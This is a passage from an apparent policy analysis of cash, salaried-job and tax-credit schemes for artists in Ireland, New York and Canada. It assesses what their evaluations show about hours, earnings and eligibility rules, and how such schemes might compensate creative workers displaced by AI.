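The Irish government said tax revenue and welfare savings reduced the trial's cost from €105 million to just under €72 million. But the yearly costs in its press release add up to €114.3 million. Subtracting the €42.2 million of tax revenue and welfare savings from that total gives €72.0 million, while subtracting it from €105 million gives about €63 million. The net cost that Alma used for the ratio therefore matches the larger total.

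The press release does not explain the difference, but the extension of the trial probably accounts for much of it. Three years of payments to 2,000 people cost €101.4 million, and the control group's fees add about €2 million, so €105 million looks like the cost of the original three-year trial with a little administration. The trial was due to end in August 2025, but the government agreed in June to extend it until February 2026, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). The extension gave each artist another €8,450, according to The Journal's *Tánaiste said he is supportive of extending the basic income* (2025). Alma's table includes a full year of costs for 2025, and the last four months of payments that year would come to about €11 million.

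That explanation doesn't fit the 2022 column, which shows €7.1 million. The department backdated payments to August, and at least four months of payments would have cost more than €11 million. Alma may also have adjusted earlier costs to 2025 prices, as it did with the benefits.

The ratio varies by year, from 1.31 in 2023 to 1.75 in 2025. The government published the analysis in September 2025, so the 2025 figure must include a forecast for at least the last few months of the year.

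### More art at lower prices

Alma also projected that expanding the scheme would give the public more art at lower prices. This is a standard prediction, because if artists have more time and produce more while demand for art stays the same, they will have to charge less to sell it all.

The trial found no difference in commission prices between recipients and similar artists in the control group, but it couldn't have detected a fall in prices across the whole market, because both groups sell in the same market. If recipients had painted so many more portraits that the price of a portrait fell by 5%, painters in the control group would have had to charge 5% less too, and the difference between the groups would still have been zero. Any such fall was probably small with only 2,000 recipients, but the trial doesn't show what paying every artist in the country would do to prices.

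The same difficulty affects the €21.8 million of extra arts income. When a recipient wins a commission that would otherwise have gone to another artist, the survey records a gain for the recipient, but society gains much less. Some of the control group's decline could even be due to recipients winning work at its expense. The surveys don't show how much, and the control group had other reasons to struggle, including high inflation and a shortage of affordable workspace.

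If prices did fall, buyers would benefit at the expense of artists. An artist whose fees drop by 10% has to sell about 11% more to earn the same, and an artist without the payment would have nothing to make up for the lost income. Some recipients told Dagg that relations with artists who had missed out were already tense, that they felt guilty, and that they kept the payment secret outside their close circle. Cheaper art would be a serious drawback for a scheme meant to help people displaced by AI, because AI is already pushing down the price of their work.

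### From Irish artists to people displaced by AI

The trial began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI spread while it was running. Recipients and the control group faced the same new competition, so comparing them measures the effect of the payment, not of AI. The department kept its original survey questions throughout the trial so that it could compare answers over time, which left no room to add questions about AI.

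After a year, 26.2% of recipients and 37.6% of the control group gave a lack of jobs or clients as a reason they had been unable to work in the arts. After adjusting for the difference between the groups at the start, the payment reduced this share by 8.6 percentage points. Recipients may have had more time to look for clients, or they may have minded less about lacking them because they could work on their own projects. Either would help a displaced illustrator, but if AI has reduced the total number of commissions, the client she finds may be one that another illustrator loses.

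The department recorded each applicant's main art form, and Alma compared the effects across art forms, so a researcher could use the existing data to check whether the payment did more for artists in fields that AI has entered, such as illustration, than for dancers or circus performers. But the data would still leave out many of the people with the most to lose from AI, because applicants had to show that their work was art as Irish law defines it. The definition includes literature, film, music and circus, among others, but does not obviously cover a copywriter's advertisements or a translator's instruction manuals.

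Everyone in the trial also had some experience in the arts or recent training when they applied, and had lived through the pandemic, which closed theatres and venues. Prices were rising fast when the payments began. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of shocks that hit both equally, but €325 a week may do more for people who have just used up their savings. People claiming benefits may have refused the payment for fear of losing them, which would make recipients less typical of the poorest artists. Sanders and Piggott add that a permanent scheme could persuade more people to become artists, and the payment might affect those people differently.

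The government has since made the scheme permanent and will pay a new group of 2,000 artists the same weekly amount for three years, but payments to the first group ended in February 2026. Many of the people Dagg interviewed feared going back to precarious work that would leave them little time or energy for their art. If recipients have kept their extra arts income since the payments ended, a few years of support might be enough to help a worker displaced by AI find new clients; if they have lost it, such a worker would need support for much longer. Baker (2026) notes in *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* that the department had still not published its final report as of 4 December 2026.

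## Cash payments to artists in the United States

Private foundations paid for Creatives Rebuild New York, the largest guaranteed income for artists in the United States. A New York State commission on recovery from COVID-19 had proposed it as a public programme, but the state left it out of the budget. The Mellon Foundation then provided $115 million, and the Ford Foundation and the Stavros Niarchos Foundation added $5 million each, according to *Jumpstarting Artist Jobs* (Spingler, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025). The organisers set aside $46.6 million for payments of $1,000 a month to 2,400 artists, and $64.1 million for a separate scheme that gave about 300 artists salaried jobs.

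In smaller pilots, the non-profit Springboard for the Arts paid artists in Saint Paul, Minnesota, $500 a month, and the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts gave artists in San Francisco emergency stipends during the pandemic. Noonan and Woronkowicz's *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* mentions both pilots but evaluates New York's payments. Those payments ran from June 2022 to March 2024 and reached enough artists to allow a detailed comparison with people who did not get the money.

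### Recipients and the applicants who missed out

More than 22,000 people applied, so the researchers could use unselected applicants as a large control group. Around the time of each recipient's last payment, Indiana University's survey centre emailed a questionnaire to the recipients and to 18,812 unselected applicants. About 56% of the recipients answered, compared with 23% of the control group. In Ireland, 97% of the control group was still taking part after a year.

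A low response rate can undo the benefit of choosing recipients by lottery. If the unselected artists who were busiest with their art had no time for a questionnaire, the control group would seem to do less art than it did, and the payment would appear to have a larger effect. The opposite could happen if unselected artists who had given up art saw no reason to answer the survey.

The New York lottery also gave disadvantaged applicants better odds, so recipients and the control group would have differed even if everyone had replied. Among those who replied, 12.6% of recipients lived in rural areas, compared with 5.3% of the control group.

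Noonan and Woronkowicz corrected for both problems by weighting the answers. They estimated each applicant's chance of answering the survey from details on the application form, such as age, race, location and art form. They weighted each answer by one divided by that chance, so a person with a one-in-five chance of answering counted as five people. They did the same for the chance of getting the payment. After weighting, the rural share was 5.6% among recipients and 5.4% in the control group.

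Weights can only balance characteristics that researchers know about, and the New York researchers did not know how many hours people worked or how much they earned before the payments began. They therefore could not subtract initial gaps between the groups, as the Irish researchers did using their first survey. An initial gap as large as Ireland's, 1.2 hours a week, would account for half of the fall in non-arts work that Noonan and Woronkowicz attribute to the money.

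Paperwork may also have made the paid artists different from the control group. About 400 of the artists first picked never sent in the documents the organisers requested, and people from a waiting list took their places. Everyone who received money had therefore completed paperwork that the control group never faced, and people who do so may also be better at finding work.

### Why cash can lower an artist's earnings

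Economists usually assume that people would rather have free time than work, and that they work for the wage. If so, an extra $1,000 a month should lead people to work less. Throsby (1994), in *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour*, assumed instead that artists also get satisfaction from making art. In this model an artist divides a fixed amount of working time between art and other work. Lₐ is the share that goes to art, and the artist chooses it to

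maximise U(x, Lₐ)

subject to p·x = wₐ·Lₐ + wₙ·(1 − Lₐ) + V, and x ≥ m.

U is the artist's satisfaction, which rises with x, the goods she consumes, and with the time she spends on art. The second line is her budget. Her spending, at prices p, must equal her earnings from art, at wage wₐ, and from other work, at wage wₙ, plus any money V she gets without working. She also needs at least m to live on. Other work adds to her satisfaction only through the goods it pays for.

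Suppose an illustrator works 160 hours a month and needs $2,400 to live on. Her art brings in $5 an hour and an office job pays $25. She would earn $4,000 if she worked only at the office, and each hour she moves to art reduces that by $20. She can therefore spend up to 80 hours on art and still earn $2,400, with $400 from art and $2,000 from the office.

She now receives $1,000 a month, so she needs to earn only $1,400 and can spend 130 hours on art. Her income from art rises to $650 and her office pay falls to $750. She earns $1,000 less than before but still has $2,400 to spend, and she has 50 more hours a month for the work she prefers.

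This illustrator wants only the minimum and time for art. Another artist, who would also like to see a dentist, might move only ten hours to art, lose $200 of earnings and keep the remaining $800. The model therefore predicts that artists will move hours to art, but how many depends on their tastes. It cannot predict whether cash makes artists work less overall, because Throsby holds total working time fixed.

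AI can have the opposite effect by reducing what artists earn from the work that supports their art. If the office job is copywriting and competition from AI cuts the pay to $20 an hour, the illustrator can afford only 53 hours of art instead of 80. With the monthly payment, she could afford 120. Stephen Roll, who studied the New York scheme, expects this kind of pressure. He notes in *Guaranteed income improved artists' finances, innovation* (Brown School at Washington University) that companies increasingly use AI for graphic design and advertising, jobs that could support artists while they develop their own work.

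### How the New York artists used the money

Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than the control group, which averaged 19.4 hours. They spent 2.4 fewer hours on work outside the arts, for which the control group averaged 15.3. Hours in related work, such as teaching music, hardly differed. Recipients worked about two more hours a week in total. When Noonan and Woronkowicz adjusted for further characteristics, recipients still spent around 3.5 more hours on art, but the reduction in their work outside the arts was larger, and they worked as little as half an hour more in total.

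These totals include time spent on personal artistic projects, even if nobody paid for the work, as Woronkowicz and Noonan explain in *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*. Their main finding, that artists did not stop working, depends on counting this time as work. A taxpayer who counts only paid work would put more emphasis on the 2.4 hours that recipients gave up.

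The programme spent about $60 on payments for each extra hour of art. In Ireland, where the gain after two years was 11 hours, the figure was about €30. But Noonan and Woronkowicz warn against treating hours as a measure of benefit. Some recipients were ill or caring for relatives, and for them a few more hours may have meant they could keep working as artists.

Recipients also earned less from work outside the arts, by about $3,700 a year compared with the control group's $13,800, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They reported earning about $7,300 less from art and $11,600 less in total, but these two estimates are very uncertain. The published figures are consistent with an effect on total earnings anywhere from a loss of about $32,000 to a gain of about $9,000.

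Artists' incomes vary widely, and some respondents probably made mistakes on the form. The survey let them report earnings by the week, month or year, so someone who entered a yearly income of $40,000 as weekly pay would appear to earn more than $2 million a year. Noonan and Woronkowicz therefore repeated the analysis with a cap on high earnings, but the fall in arts earnings was still not statistically significant.

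A fall of $11,600 would nearly cancel the $12,000 a year that recipients received, leaving them only $400 better off. Noonan and Woronkowicz regard this as consistent with Throsby's model. Like the illustrator, the artists would have used the money to replace earnings while keeping their total income about the same. But other evidence makes such a large fall unlikely. Roll and colleagues found that the payments reduced debt and financial stress, and recipients could hardly have paid down much debt with an extra $400 a year. Pontone, in *How Does Basic Income Impact Artists’ Lives?*, reports that recipients generally used the money for debts, bills and savings, and NASAA's *From the Field* reports a 19% reduction in food insecurity. A fall of $3,700 fits these results much better, since it would leave recipients about $8,300 better off.

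Roll and colleagues found no reduction in recipients' other income, which also conflicts with the smaller figure. They used payment-card records as well as surveys. Card records do not depend on memory, but they can miss earnings paid in cash or into another account. Even if some earnings fell, the artists kept most of the money.

Roll and colleagues also found that recipients were more motivated and more satisfied with the quality and impact of their work. NASAA reports a 29% reduction in severe anxiety and depression. These results, like those on hours, were self-reported near the end of a programme that recipients may have wanted funders to repeat. Creatives Rebuild New York also paid for the evaluation by Woronkowicz and Noonan.

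### How people in general respond to $1,000 a month

The OpenResearch trial, which paid people on low incomes the same monthly amount as New York but for three years, provides a benchmark. The 2,000 people in the control group received $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). More than 95% of participants answered the surveys, and the researchers also used administrative records and a mobile phone app, so they depended less on people's memories than the New York researchers did.

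The 2024 version of the *NBER Working Paper* reported that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week and that their yearly income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. In a later version, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, that their income fell by about $1,800, and that the share of them in the labour market dropped by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the earlier version. Another version puts the fall in income at about $2,000, or roughly $17 for every $100 in payments. The New York artists earned about $31 less from work outside the arts for every $100 they received.

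The effect on working hours varied widely between groups. Single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less than those in the control group, while recipients who were not single parents showed no clear change, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Younger adults worked 1.8 hours less, partly because some may have gone back to education.

The New York artists worked more after receiving cash and the OpenResearch participants worked less, but some of that difference might disappear if the OpenResearch participants had counted their hobbies as work, the way the artists counted unpaid art. Vivalt and colleagues did look for other productive uses of the time, such as education, and found too little to make up for the lost work. An artist's unpaid work may still produce something that the public enjoys or that sells later, while rest mainly benefits the person resting. This distinction matters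 for creative workers displaced by AI, who may have no paid art to return to. A commercial illustrator who spends the extra time looking for work in a shrinking market is more like the OpenResearch participants than like a poet who finally has time to write.

The two randomised trials also differed on wellbeing. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients felt better in the first year but then returned to the control group's level. Ireland's artists still reported less depression and anxiety than the control group after two years, and the estimated effects had grown. This may be because the Irish payment was larger, and artists may also have benefited from spending more time on work they cared about. The New York data cannot be used to separate these explanations, because researchers surveyed both groups only once.

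### Why arts earnings rose in Ireland but not in New York

In both places, cash moved artists' time from other jobs to art. Only in Ireland, however, did recipients clearly earn more from art.

| | New York | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per year | $12,000 | €16,900 |
| Planned length | 18 months | three years |
| Extra weekly hours on art | 3.9 | 11 after two years |
| Fewer weekly hours on other work | 2.4 | more than 3 |
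| Change in yearly earnings from art | no clear change | about +€6,000 |
| Change in yearly earnings from other work | −$3,700 | about −€3,400 |

Random noise in the survey probably does not explain the whole difference between the American and Irish results. After Noonan and Woronkowicz capped the highest incomes, the remaining spread was small enough that they should have been able to detect a rise of $3,000 a year in arts earnings. Ireland's rise was about twice that.

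The size of the payment probably matters. Ireland paid about $18,000 a year at the exchange rates of the time, about 50% more than New York. About 80% of New York's applicants lived in New York City, where living costs are high. The organisers' measure of financial need puts the cost of basic needs above $100,000 a year for a single parent with two children in parts of the city. A recipient in that position could not give up much other work. But in Throsby's model even a small payment raises earnings from art a little, because the artist sells some of what she makes in the extra hours. In New York the artists made more art without clearly earning more from it, which suggests that much of the additional work was unpaid.

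The length of the payments could explain why. An artist may need years to finish a novel or find buyers for a new kind of picture, and someone who knows the money will stop after 18 months has less reason to begin. Irish recipients were promised three years of payments, and their extra time on art kept growing, reaching almost 8 hours a week after a year, compared with 3.9 hours for New York's artists after 18 months. The New York artists' earnings might have risen later, but this is unknown because researchers surveyed the recipients again three months after the last payment without surveying the control group.

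New York also chose artists with low incomes, while Ireland set no income limit. This could help to explain the lower earnings in New York, since poorer artists might use the money to catch up on rent before investing in their careers. It is a poor explanation for the smaller shift towards art, however. Throsby's model predicts that artists who are just getting by will move the most hours from other jobs to art, because they hold those jobs out of a need for money.

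Another possibility is that New York's broad definition of an artist brought in people whose work rarely sells. It included people who pass on traditions or serve their communities, and excluded purely commercial work such as wedding photography. If commercial success explained the results, recipients in the more commercial fields of design, film, media and music should have responded differently from the others. Noonan and Woronkowicz found little difference, although they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

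Differences in study design remain a serious possible explanation for the earnings results. If the more successful artists in New York's control group were more likely to answer the survey, recipients would look worse off than they were. Comparing both groups' tax records would settle much of this, since the records would cover people who ignored the survey. For now, the evidence that cash gives artists more time for art is much stronger than the evidence that it raises their earnings. A government that funds displaced creative workers should not count on recipients' extra earnings to pay back part of the cost.

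### Salaried jobs instead of cash

The other half of Creatives Rebuild New York gave 307 artists a salary of $65,000 a year for two years, with health insurance and other benefits. They worked with 126 community organisations, often dividing the week between the organisation's projects and their own art. The organisations also received between $25,000 and $100,000 a year, according to Figueroa, Aramendi and Westphal's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts*.

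The jobs cost about $209,000 per artist, based on a $64.1 million budget for 307 artists. That was almost eleven times the cost of the cash strand, which was about $19,400 per artist. Salaries and benefits took $49.9 million of the jobs budget and support for the organisations took $11.7 million, according to Urban Institute's *In New York, an Artist Employment Program Funded 300 Artists to Work* (2024).

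The jobs made a bigger difference to income for the artists who got them. More than half of those who answered a survey by Figueroa and colleagues had earned under $35,000 in the year before. 86% said their salary in the programme met their basic needs, and 91% said it gave them a sense of security. Health insurance let some of them see a dentist or an optician, though 46% said their monthly spending on health care had gone up.

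Figueroa and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement the jobs caused, because only 140 artists answered and there was no control group. The artists were also unlikely to be typical. They had to apply with an organisation, reviewers picked 98 partnerships from 1,800 eligible applications, and 80% of the artists in the evaluation already knew the organisation they joined. These artists may have been better connected than people who entered the cash lottery alone.

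Salaried jobs also give artists less control over their time than a guaranteed income does. About three-quarters of the artists had enough time for their own art, but 17% had little or none, and some organisations expected more hours than the artists wanted to give. In an Urban Institute survey of 34 organisations, more than a fifth found it hard to agree on hours or working arrangements.

But the public gets a service for its money. Of the 56 organisations that responded to Figueroa and colleagues, 73% said they had engaged more deeply with their communities and about half said their programmes had improved. The artists taught classes, painted murals and collected immigrants' stories. The value of this work is hard to measure, but taxpayers who object to paying artists for nothing in return may find this arrangement easier to accept.

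Artists can also lose benefits when their income rises. In the survey by Figueroa and colleagues, 30% had lost some means-tested support, such as the public health insurance programme Medicaid. In the Urban Institute's survey of 98 artists, 13% no longer qualified for a social insurance programme. The surveys asked different questions, but in both a substantial minority had lost a lasting entitlement by taking a job that would end after two years.

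Both strands ended when the foundations' money ran out. In the second-to-last month of the jobs programme, over 40% of the artists surveyed by the Urban Institute felt financially insecure. BK Reader's *Artist Employment Program Put to the Test in NYC* reports that some organisations hired their artists full-time, but most artists in the evaluation by Figueroa and colleagues went back to independent contracting. The salary had made up for lost client income but had not brought them new clients. If AI has permanently reduced demand for an illustrator's work, a two-year job will help her afterwards only if she gains skills or contacts that someone will pay for.

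The economist Michael Rushton recommends in ArtsJournal first asking what problem a proposal is meant to solve. Cash suits a government that wants to help as many displaced artists as possible pay their bills and keep making art. Jobs make more sense if the aim is to give artists health insurance and regular work, or to bring art to places that lack it, but the same budget will help far fewer artists.

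Jobs schemes also strain the organisations that run them. The 18th Street Arts Center in California used a $3.31 million state grant to hire 18 artists for a year at $65,000 each, plus up to $50,000 for each project. Spingler and colleagues report that its staff grew suddenly from 15 to 33, and that when the grant ended it had to make cuts and could not keep any of the artists. Seattle's Hope Corps, which pays artists through grants instead of employing them, also started with one-off federal money, but the city now funds it from a dedicated local tax.

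## Deciding who qualifies for payment

Cash schemes for artists attract many more applicants than they can fund. Creatives Rebuild New York paid about one in ten applicants, and Ireland's pilot paid about one in four eligible applicants. An agency can choose recipients by lottery, financial need or artistic merit. To compensate for displacement, it can also limit payment to people who prove that they lost work to AI. Each rule requires different evidence and leaves out different people.

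### Ireland's lottery

Ireland's permanent scheme opened for applications in April 2026, with 2,000 places each paying €325 a week for three years. Applicants do not have to be poor, and nobody judges the quality of their work. The culture department draws names at random from the people who qualify. It calls this the fairest method when it can't pay everyone, because each eligible person has the same chance and human bias plays less of a part (Government of Ireland, *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026*, 2026). Artists who are chosen cannot enter the next draw, so they can receive the money for at most three years in every six.

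Drawing names takes little work and is easy to check. The accounting firm EY verified the pilot's draw, according to the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament. Deciding who may enter takes much more work. More than 10,000 people applied in 2026, but by late November the department had selected only 1,247, Baker reports. It had approved 780 by mid-October and notified about 450 more a month later, according to Loughlin (2026) in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'*. The department will fill the remaining places once it has settled every appeal, and it has promised to backdate payments to September.

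So far 166 people have appealed against being ruled ineligible. The department has rejected 150 of the appeals and is still considering the other 16. The rejections are weak evidence that the original decisions were right, because applicants can appeal only on the ground that officials did not follow the process, and they have five working days to do it. Some called the process "prejudicial" and "maddening", according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026).

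Artists have also complained that the new scheme's conditions are stricter than the pilot's, and a comparison of the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme* (2022) with its *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* shows that they are.

| | 2022 pilot | 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of artistic work | two | three |
| Proofs from Irish organisations | no minimum | at least two |
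| Age limit for most proofs | five years | three years |
| Invoices | accepted | not accepted |
| Website or portfolio | accepted | not accepted |
| Places for recent graduates | up to 200 | up to 100 |

Stricter proof requirements exclude hobbyists, but also working artists who keep poor records. In the pilot, officials accepted about nine in ten applicants. They have not disclosed how many they turned down in 2026.

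The application takes 45 to 90 minutes, so 10,000 applicants spent between 7,500 and 15,000 hours on it. At least four in five of them will get nothing. In a lottery, an artist who can't pay her rent has the same chance as one with a wealthy partner.

In a public consultation in Ireland, most respondents preferred other rules to random selection. The Government of Ireland's *Public consultation confirms overwhelming support* reports that, of more than 17,000 respondents, 47% wanted the state to choose recipients by economic need, 37.5% by track record or artistic merit, and 14% at random. Respondents chose to take part, and more than 7,400 of them were artists who were not receiving the payment, so the result is not a reliable guide to Irish public opinion.

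Even if a scheme has no means test, its payments can reduce a recipient's means-tested benefits. When Ireland's social protection department calculates Disability Allowance, it adds the €325 weekly arts payment to a person's earnings. It ignores the first €165 of weekly earnings and half of the next €210, but counts everything above €375. A disabled artist with no other earnings would lose about €80 a week of her allowance and keep €245 of the arts payment, before tax. If she already earned €165 a week from art, she would lose about €220 and be only €105 better off.

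Other benefits limit how much recipients can work. Carers lose Carer's Allowance if they work more than 18.5 hours a week, and recipients in the pilot spent nearly 24 hours a week on creative work. Invalidity Pension has no means test, but it is for people who cannot work, and the arts scheme pays only people with an active practice. The Oireachtas' *Artists' Remuneration* (2022) records that Aengus Ó Snodaigh, a member of parliament, asked ministers in June 2022, before the pilot's first payments, how they would protect disabled artists' benefits. The 2026 scheme still treats the payment as earnings.

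### Testing need in New York

Creatives Rebuild New York combined a lottery with a test of need. It measured need with the Self-Sufficiency Standard, which sets a different income threshold for each type of household and each part of the state because rent and childcare costs vary by place. The organisers entered some applicants in the draw several times, including disabled people, carers and people with a criminal record. They also guaranteed a place to at least one artist from every county.

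The organisers checked only the people they had drawn, which saved them from examining more than 20,000 sets of bank and tax records. One company verified income and another verified residence. Contracted artists decided whether each person was an artist, without judging the quality of the person's work. Fewer than 8% failed, according to Noonan and Woronkowicz. The failures included five applications that used the same fraudulent identity papers.

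Paperwork probably excluded more people than dishonesty did. About 400 people, roughly one in six of those first drawn, never sent their documents despite at least five reminders. Some may have known they would not qualify, but others may have been ill or unwilling to share their financial records.

The budget for the cash payments was about $3.4 million more than the payments, or $1,400 per artist. If the difference covered all outreach, eligibility checks and payment handling, administration used about 7% of the budget.

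An income test would work less well for people displaced by AI, because it measures poverty rather than lost income. A musician who was poor long before generative AI would pass. An illustrator who earned $70,000 last year and has since lost half her clients could fail, either because the test uses last year's tax return or because her husband has a good salary.

New York checked incomes once, for payments lasting 18 months. A permanent scheme would have to recheck them, and an artist whose income recovered to a few dollars over a strict limit would lose $12,000 a year. The agency could reduce the payment gradually as income rose, but it would then need to know each artist's income throughout the year, which few freelancers can predict.

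### Judging the quality of the work

Under a merit rule, artists have to convince a jury that their work is good. The Canada Council for the Arts chooses projects this way and has C$357 million to spend in 2026–27, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *New kid on the block* (2026).

Rushton (2026), in *A Not Worthwhile Canadian Initiative*, argues that public money should go to good art, and that people who know something about art should choose it. If the aim is to fund culture as a public good, this is a strong objection to a lottery among everyone who can prove they are an artist.

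Selecting by merit takes a lot of time, however. If three jurors each spent 20 minutes on every one of Ireland's 10,000 applications, they would need 10,000 hours in total, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person. In an *Art Problems* column about the Guggenheim Fellowship, a prestigious American award, Johnson (2026) warns that applying also takes a lot of time and that almost everyone gets rejected.

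Ireland's lottery involves some selection by merit, even though officials don't assess the work themselves. Many of the proofs they accept rely on others' judgement, such as an Arts Council grant, a place on a prize shortlist or a newspaper review. Membership of certain artists' organisations also counts, and the department chose those organisations by how demanding their entry requirements are. Artists can use tax returns and royalties instead, but those whom funders and galleries have overlooked will find it harder to enter the draw.

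Artistic merit is a poor way to identify displaced workers. A jury judging on merit would probably choose a celebrated painter who has lost no clients over a competent illustrator of company brochures who has lost all of hers.

### Canada's tax credit

A government can cut artists' taxes instead of choosing whom to pay. In its budget of 5 November 2026, Canada proposed a Canada Creative Credit on up to C$45,000 a year of "net business income derived from original and creative artistic works", as quoted by Rushton. Ministers said it would mean no tax on artists' first C$45,000. The credit is non-refundable, so it can reduce a person's tax to zero but never produces a payment.

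Tedds (2026), in *If Ireland Has a Basic Income for Artists*, works out who would gain from a tax credit on artistic income. Canadians already pay no federal income tax on their first C$16,452, so an artist with no other income gets nothing from the credit until her art earns more than that. Above that point she saves 14 cents on each dollar, up to about C$4,000 when she earns C$45,000. People whose salaries already use up their tax-free amount benefit from the first dollar their art brings in.

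| Net income from art | Salary from another job | Federal tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| C$15,000 | none | nothing |
| C$25,000 | none | about C$1,200 |
| C$45,000 | none | about C$4,000 |
| C$15,000 | C$80,000 | C$2,100 |

The artists in the first and last rows sell the same amount of art, but only the one with the well-paid job gets help. Tedds, who earns a salary as well as royalties, could benefit, and jokes that every lawyer with a novel would find a way to qualify.

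Michael Maranda, of York University's Goldfarb Art Gallery, estimated how much visual artists would save, using 2017 survey data adjusted for inflation. According to the results, quoted by MediaPolicy.ca, the average artist would save C$419, the bottom half nothing and the next 30% negligible amounts. These figures are rough, and musicians or writers might save more. Maranda also ignored other tax credits, which would reduce the savings.

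Marc Miller, the culture minister, says the credit will help artists make a living from their art, and François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, links the government's cultural spending to Canadian sovereignty, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada launches consultations on the Canada Creative Credit* (2026). Griffin's *Tax changes and benefits you may have missed in Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Ottawa artist Eryn O'Neill found the promise encouraging.

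The design makes sense if the aim is to help people who already sell some art to sell more. A painter whose income from art rises from C$20,000 to C$40,000 would owe no federal income tax on the increase. But the ministers do not answer Tedds's objection that the poorest artists gain nothing. They could answer it by making the credit refundable, which would give its value in cash to people who owe no tax.

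Rushton also objects on grounds of fairness, arguing that a novelist, a credit union employee and a furniture maker who each earn C$60,000 should pay the same tax. Tax relief for artists is also a weak response to displacement, because it shrinks when an artist loses work. If an illustrator's income fell from C$45,000 to C$30,000, her tax saving would fall from about C$4,000 to C$1,900.

The main advantage of a credit is that tax officials can run it without juries or random draws. They would still have to decide which income comes from "artistic works", and the government is consulting on the definition until January 2027.

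### Proving that AI took the work

The closest precedent for testing whether workers were displaced is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created it in 1962 and let the programme's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

A group of workers from the same workplace, their union or their employer could petition the US Department of Labor, which investigated whether imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Investigators looked at the firm's sales and often asked its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. If the department approved the petition, everyone laid off from that workplace during a set period could apply for retraining, and for income support that continued after unemployment insurance ran out. Workers did not have to prove individually that imports had contributed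 to their layoffs.

Evaluations of the programme disagree. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Four years later the participants were still earning less, partly because many had spent a long time in training instead of working. The comparison may also make the programme look worse than it is, since people who lose jobs to imports may have worse prospects than other unemployed people.

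*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, estimates how much workers gained from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for people who lose jobs because of foreign trade. Groups of workers petitioned for help, and which investigator they got was largely a matter of chance. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who had strict and lenient investigators. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. The comparison was possible only because investigators disagreed about similar cases, so approval depended partly on luck even though the program required proof that trade had contributed to the job losses.

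A freelancer would find such a test much harder to pass. She could use tax returns, old contracts, emails or records from an online marketplace to prove that her income fell, but they would not prove that AI was the reason. A client could confirm that it now generates its own pictures, but it has little reason to help. Investigators could question a factory's main customers, but an illustrator might have had thirty small clients. The American income support also depended on unemployment insurance, which most freelancers do not have.

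A government could approve workers in groups, by occupation. For example, if sales data showed that AI had cut demand for stock photographs, every photographer with a record of selling them could apply without explaining each lost sale. Officials would need good data on each market, though, and nobody collects such data for most commissioned work. They would also approve some photographers who were doing well.

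A scheme could require each applicant to show a fall in income. Trade Adjustment Assistance did something similar for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It paid them half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Under such a rule, an illustrator whose yearly fees fell from £8,000 to £5,250 would get £1,375 a year.

Freelancers' incomes vary from year to year even without AI, so the agency would have to compare this year's income with an average of several earlier years. Otherwise an artist who normally alternates between good and bad years would qualify after every good one. She could also delay sending invoices until January to make her loss look bigger. A graduate who cannot get a first commission because clients now use AI for small jobs may be as badly affected as anyone, but would have no earlier income to compare.

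### Commercial workers and artists' schemes

The existing artists' schemes exclude many of the workers most exposed to AI. New York's scheme did not require artists to earn money from their art, as long as they contributed to their community. But it ruled out purely commercial work, so a photographer who lived entirely from commercial jobs could not qualify.

Ireland is more generous to some commercial occupations. The pilot's guidelines listed illustrators, animators and voice-over artists as eligible, but excluded translators, copy-editors, book designers, website designers, advertising photographers, advertising copywriters and technical writers. These are only examples, so some cases remain unclear, such as an illustrator who works only for advertising agencies.

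People in an excluded occupation could apply only if they also had an eligible artistic practice. A copywriter who published poems, for example, could enter the draw as a poet. If selected, she would get €325 a week whether she had lost all of her copywriting work to AI or none of it.

The 2026 guidelines are probably harder on commercial freelancers because the department no longer accepts invoices, which are often the main record of a small commission. It accepts contracts and tax returns that show income from creative work, so an illustrator with good records could still qualify, but it says that working in arts advertising is not enough. Its stated aim is to help professional artists concentrate on their art. Excluding a copywriter fits that aim, but would be a mistake if a government used the same rules to compensate people for displacement.

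Canada has not decided whom its credit will cover. Quebec's existing tax relief for copyright income relies on a broad legal definition that includes dubbing and the recording of commercial advertisements. Ireland's separate tax exemption, which applies to up to €50,000 of income a year, covers writers, composers and visual artists whose work has cultural or artistic merit, but not performers.

Losing work may count against even an eligible illustrator. Most of the proofs Ireland accepts must date from the last three years, so if she lost her last clients to AI in 2023, she may have too little recent work to show. If she loses her clients after getting the payment, she must still prove every year that she has an active practice, or the department can remove her from the scheme and may ask for the money back.

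Ireland's scheme excludes anyone who studies full-time before the end of 2029, so recipients could not use the payment to retrain full-time for another career. The American trade programme instead tied much of its income support to training. A displacement scheme could accept older work as proof of occupation and allow recipients to study, but it would then also pay some people who had left the arts for reasons unrelated to AI.

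## Long-running state support and the number of people working in the arts

Ireland's trial and Creatives Rebuild New York each paid one group of artists for a set period, so hardly anyone is likely to have taken up an arts career because of them. A permanent payment might increase the number of artists, because school leavers could count on it when choosing a degree and painters who would have given up at 35 could carry on. If more people then competed for the same commissions, each would earn less from customers, and artists could end up about as poor as before.

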